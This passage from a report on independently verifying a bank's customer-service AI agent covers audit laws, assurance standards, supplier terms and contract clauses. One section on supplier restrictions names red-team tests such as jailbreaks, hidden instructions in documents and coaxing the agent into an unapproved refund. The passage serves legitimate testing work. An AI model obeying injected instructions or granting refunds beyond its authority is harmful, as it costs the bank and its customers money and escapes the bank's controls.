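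The AI Act also makes it harder for a provider to try several notified bodies in search of a favorable assessment. The provider may choose which body to apply to, but must declare in writing that it has not lodged the same application with another. The bank's contract could require a similar declaration covering every firm that has tested the same version of the agent.

### American rules for employers and banks

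New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers that use automated tools to screen candidates to have an independent bias audit from the past year and publish a summary, but enforcement is weak. The auditor must not have helped to use, develop or distribute the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. The employer or vendor can still pay for the audit. The law does not specify what access the auditor gets.

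*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024), which draws on experience of performing these audits, says the audited company may pay the auditor if there are rigorous safeguards against conflicts of interest. It also calls for public criteria, accredited auditors and at least some disclosure of the results. It criticizes AI audit laws in general for concentrating on independence and giving little guidance on how to do the work. Under such laws, two auditors could both qualify as independent but do work of very different quality.

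Few employers appear to have published an audit. Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Null Compliance*, searched the websites of 391 employers and found audit reports for 18 of them, about 5%. The other 373 were not necessarily breaking the law, which covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human decisions. Each employer judges for itself whether its tool does, so outsiders cannot tell an exempt employer from one that ignores the law.

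In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported that the responsible city agency had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 potential cases. Penalties are $500 to $1,500 per violation, so an employer might reasonably decide that an audit would cost more than the expected penalties for skipping it.

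Current US guidance on how banks should check their models does not cover the example bank's agent. In April 2026 the federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance with the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which covers traditional statistical models and non-generative AI. Footnote 3 excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-moving, though banks should still apply suitable controls to it. The guidance is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank solely for departing from it.

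Its principles would still suit the agent. Under the guidance, banks should validate the models they buy, using "internal or outside parties", even if the vendor withholds the code and data. The guidance also calls for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by experts with enough independence to stay objective and enough standing to get things changed. It treats the rigour of a review as more important than the reviewer's place in the organisation. That is sensible for a bank looking for its own faults, but an insurer needs more. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* classes validation under the 2011 guidance as self-assessment, even when outside contractors do it, unless there are robust safeguards against conflicts of interest.

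The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, has partly filled the gap. In its April bulletin, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the OCC said the agencies planned to request information on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In November, OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for those systems that explicitly covers customer service. The framework uses the government's new term, "super intelligence", for what earlier rules called AI.

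Under this framework, the consequences of a failure matter more than how advanced the technology is. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents, so the bank's refund tool deserves more testing than the agent's fluent explanations. According to Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), the framework creates no new expectations for banks, and the independence of testing may depend on the stakes. An examiner may therefore ask who tested the refund tool, but the framework does not require the bank to hire anyone.

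*State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that state agencies supervise about 79% of American banks and that their umbrella group has published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners. A verifier could ask for the same documents, which the bank may have to prepare anyway.

The model supplier and the verifier are also third parties under federal guidance from 2023, so the bank has to vet its verifier much as it would any other supplier. The guidance advises banks to consider audit rights, incident notice and subcontracting when they negotiate contracts. The Consumer Bankers Association's *Joint Trade TPRM Roundtable* (2026) calls the guidance a strong foundation that does not currently need large-scale revision.

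### Rules for model developers

The bank's supplier faces separate rules. In the EU, the code of practice for general-purpose AI commits its signatories to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. Charnock and colleagues point out that the code leaves "appropriate" undefined in practice, and they proposed their three access levels for that reason. The code covers evaluations for the developer's own risk assessment and does not give a customer's verifier a right to access the model.

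Three American states passed laws on third-party audits in 2026. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* summarises them. It is optimistic about the laws, as might be expected from a group that campaigns for AI legislation and advised lawmakers on these measures.

| State | What the 2026 measures do | Likely effect on the bank |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois (SB 315) | Require developers of the strongest models to have annual independent audits, with rules on access, record-keeping and publication | The supplier may have an audit report the verifier can use |
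| California (SB 813 and AB 1405) | Start work on standards for auditors, create a state register and bar unregistered auditors | The verifier may have to register |
| Virginia (HB 797) | Directs a state commission to study and recommend licensing for auditors | None yet |

California's register of AI auditors could affect the bank most directly, even though the bank develops no models. According to the Transparency Coalition, AB 1405 bars any unregistered person or company from offering or conducting an AI audit. If the law's definition of an audit covers tests of deployed systems, the verifier would need to register before working at the bank.

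Laws like the one in Illinois require audits, though no one has yet settled how to do them well. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it remains very hard to build tests that reliably measure what they are meant to, and that experts disagree about which risks matter most. An annual audit could still confirm simpler facts, such as whether a developer followed its own published safety procedure.

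The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Its signatories are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. It covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the administration was considering giving the accord legal force.

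The accord originally had no dates, but the White House published some on 3 December (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By 31 December 2026, each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

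The published list sets no date by which the auditors must finish. It also does not specify what they may see, what they must keep secret, how independent they must be or who will read their reports. An "external" auditor could be a firm that earns most of its income from advising the company it audits. The deadline for hiring auditors also falls awkwardly, a month before the deadline for the minimum standards, which each company writes for itself. An auditor could usefully comment on a draft of those standards, but it would be checking its own work if it later audited compliance with them.

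The accord's value to the bank depends on whether its supplier shares the audit results. If the supplier is a signatory, the bank could ask for the auditor's name, the scope of the audit and at least a summary of the findings, but the accord's listed commitments don't oblige the supplier to provide them.

### Voluntary standards

AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations of AI, sets "minimum operating conditions". According to Charnock and colleagues, one is that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the particular characteristics they are evaluating. This suits the bank better than a fixed list of access rights, because a verifier checking quoted fees would need the tariff and the agent's answers, while one explaining wrong fees would also need traces. However, the standard does not specify which method of access each case requires, so the bank and the verifier could disagree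 about what is sufficient. Their contract should therefore specify the access needed to verify each claim.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Brundage and colleagues, proposes four AI Assurance Levels designed for developers. The levels mostly describe how much an auditor relies on the audited company's word.

| Level | What the auditor can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Speak mainly about a particular system, relying heavily on information from the company | The best current practice, recommended as a baseline |
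| AAL-2 | Use more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and look at the company as a whole | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Take still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Labelling the bank's report "AAL-1" could mislead an insurer, because the bank is not a developer and its verifier would not examine a developer's training, security or governance. The idea behind the levels, grading assurance by how much the verifier takes on trust, applies better. For example, a verifier relies less on the bank's word if it checks the length of the bank's list of last month's conversations against the supplier's invoice than if it simply accepts the list. The report should list each assumption the verifier makes, so that an insurer can decide which ones it accepts.

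Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose their financial relationships, use standard terms of engagement and observe a waiting period when staff move between auditors and AI companies. They propose a non-profit body that would oversee auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. This would address a weakness in Local Law 144, under which an auditor can meet the independence rules and still do poor work.

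The rules of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) are more established, but they cover the certification of AI management systems, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures by which an organisation manages its AI. ISO/IEC 42001 sets the requirements for these systems. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets extra requirements for the bodies that audit and certify them, and builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifying management systems.

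ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires a certification body to protect its clients' confidential information through legally enforceable agreements, and bars it from selling consultancy on management systems. If one of its auditors previously advised a client on its management system, the recognised safeguard is to keep that person off the client's audits for at least two years. The client normally pays for certification, which usually runs in three-year cycles with yearly surveillance audits.

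A bank could hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate while its agent quoted last year's tariff, as long as the bank had a working procedure for finding and correcting such errors. The certificate helps an insurer judge how the bank is likely to respond to faults. The closer models for evidence about the agent itself are ISO/IEC 17025, for testing laboratories, and ISO/IEC 17065, for bodies that certify products and services.

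### When the supplier's terms forbid the tests

The bank's agreement with its verifier does not bind the model supplier, and the supplier's standard terms may prohibit part of the work. Many suppliers ban attempts to get round their safeguards, which a test of resistance to attack involves. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes how such terms deter honest researchers, who fear losing their accounts or being sued.

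| Common restriction | Test that it may forbid | Permission the bank should request |
|---|---|---|
| No bypassing of safeguards | Jailbreaks and hidden instructions in documents | Named types of attack, on agreed dates |
| No harmful or illegal requests | Questions about fraud, threats or self-harm | An exception for the verifier's test prompts |
| No reverse engineering | Use of word probabilities to study the model, and perhaps fingerprints that detect a change | Checks for changes, with no attempt to copy the model |
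| No use of answers to build competing models | Training a small scoring model on the agent's answers | Use of the scorer in this test only |
| No sharing of accounts or keys | The verifier calling the model with the bank's key | A test account that the verifier may use |
| Limits on traffic | A run of several thousand conversations | A temporary increase |

Some of these restrictions are ambiguous. If a tester persuades the agent to refund £80 without approval, the tester has got around the bank's rule but perhaps none of the supplier's safeguards. The supplier's monitoring software may not distinguish between the two. If it detects a burst of attacks and suspends the account, the live agent will stop answering customers. A separate key may not prevent this, because a suspension can cover every key on an account. The staging agent should have its own account, and the supplier should confirm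 in writing that suspending that account will not affect production.

Brundage and colleagues propose legal safe harbours for auditors who act in good faith and follow established good practice. Until such a safe harbour covers the bank's verifier, the verifier needs individual permission. A large supplier may not negotiate with a small customer, but the bank can at least ask whether the supplier has a standard process for approving security tests.

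### The bank's contract

The terms below are a starting point for the bank's lawyers. They leave out publication, which the earlier discussion of payment covered.

| Clause | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Access | The verifier receives the permissions in the attached table for three weeks. The bank answers requests for more within two working days and gives written reasons for any refusal. Delays caused by the bank extend the test. |
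| Supplier's consent | No test that uses the supplier's model begins until the supplier has approved the types of test, the account and the dates in writing. |
| Data handling | The verifier uses customer data only for this engagement, inside the bank's network, and returns or deletes any copies at the end. |
| Incident notice | Each side tells the other of a suspected breach within 12 hours and keeps the relevant logs. |
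| Scope statement | Every version of the report includes the agreed statement of what the verifier tested, what it left out and what it took on trust. |
| Liability | The verifier pays for losses it causes by exceeding its permissions and, up to an agreed limit, by careless work. The limit does not apply to deliberate misreporting. |

The contract needs to limit delays in granting access, because the bank can weaken a test through delay alone. If the bank takes ten days to create the accounts, a three-week test loses almost half its time. Charnock and colleagues suggest that following an emerging standard can reduce the time spent negotiating such terms. The DSA's ban on obstructing or unduly influencing the auditor would also be worth copying into the contract.

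The supplier should give its consent in a letter that names the verifier, and should promise there not to take action against the verifier for the approved tests. If the supplier promised this only to the bank, the verifier might not be able to enforce it. The letter should also include the promise, discussed earlier, not to train on the test questions. If the supplier refuses some tests, the verifier can run the others and list the refusals in its report. If the supplier refuses all of them, the verifier can examine only the parts that run without the model, and should not call its report a test of the agent.

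The rules on data handling depend largely on whether the verifier sees real customers' conversations. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and the similar UK law, the bank is normally the controller, which decides why and how to use the data. A verifier that works on the bank's instructions is a processor, and its contract with the bank must cover confidentiality, security, subcontractors, deletion or return of the data, and the bank's right to check compliance. The provider of a hosted judge model would be another processor, and the verifier would need the bank's authorisation to use it.

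Under data protection law, a processor follows the controller's instructions, but an independent verifier should decide for itself which conversations to examine. If it makes enough of these decisions, the law may treat it as a controller with its own duties to customers. The contract can reduce this uncertainty by fixing the purpose and the categories of data in advance and letting the verifier choose the sample within those limits.

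These duties still apply after names are removed if the bank can link a redacted conversation to a customer, because the conversation is then still personal data for the bank, and often for the verifier too. The bank must also limit the data to what the test needs. If staff of a verifier based outside the EU read conversations on a screen, the rules on international transfers may apply even though no file leaves the bank. Testing with invented customers avoids most of this work, unless their records are lightly altered copies of real ones.

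Notice of an incident has to reach the bank early enough for it to meet its own deadlines. American banks must tell regulators of a serious breach within 36 hours, according to *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026). The period starts when the bank determines that such an incident has occurred. The GDPR generally gives a controller 72 hours after it becomes aware of a breach of personal data. Under DORA, a bank must give first notice of a major incident within four hours of classifying it as major, and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of it.

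A verifier that investigated for three days before calling the bank might not cause the bank to miss a deadline, since some of these periods would not yet have started. But the delay would give an attacker with a stolen key three more days to use it. The 12-hour term therefore starts when the verifier suspects a breach, and the first message can be limited to which accounts may be affected, what data they could reach and whom to call. The bank should have the same duty to the verifier, because a breach at the bank may expose the verifier's questions. Pape reports that regulators have promised, in an unenforceable memo, to tell banks about breaches of the regulators' own systems within 72 hours. The lack of enforcement is a good reason to put such promises in a contract.

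The scope statement matters most to people who never see the contract. It should state whether the verifier tested the agent itself or reviewed tests that the bank had run. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* accepts both approaches and notes that direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping, while a review can be more efficient. For the requirements, the bank can start from its own inventory. Morrison Foerster's summary of the OCC framework suggests recording what a system is for, what it is not for, which data it may reach and which actions it may take. For the bank's agent, the statement might read:

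> Between 1 and 19 March, the verifier asked a staging copy of the agent 1,000 questions about fees, refunds and account access, five times each. It also held 50 conversations with the live agent. It did not test credit decisions, telephone calls or languages other than English. It could see the answers from the supplier's model but had no other access to the model. It relied on the bank's statement that the staging copy contained all the documents then in use. The attached table lists the changes that would cause these findings to lapse.

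The bank should have a chance to correct factual errors in this statement, such as a wrong date, but should not be able to remove an exclusion because it looks bad.

The liability terms have to cover damage during the test as well as a wrong report. If the verifier stays within its permissions and the agent pays a real refund because the bank left its staging environment connected to the live system, the bank should bear the loss. The verifier should bear any loss it causes by attacking the live agent without permission.

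The liability limit for a wrong report is harder to set. A verifier that risks no more than its fee can still profit from hiding a fault, as calculated earlier. The contract should therefore not cap liability for deliberate misreporting, though a small firm may be unable to pay and professional insurance usually excludes deliberate dishonesty. For honest mistakes, a limit of one or two million dollars that the verifier's insurance covers is more realistic. A much higher limit could drive small specialists out of the market or make them hedge every conclusion.

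Someone outside the contract may be unable to claim against the verifier. In *Caparo Industries v Dickman* (1990), the House of Lords held that a company's auditors owed no general duty of care to investors who relied on the accounts to buy shares. An insurer that reads the bank's report might be in a similar position under English law. It can ask the verifier for a reliance letter, a short agreement that lets it claim for losses caused by a careless report, up to a stated amount, and the verifier may charge for this. The verifier should know before testing starts who will rely on the report, because an insurer may need evidence that the bank never asked for.
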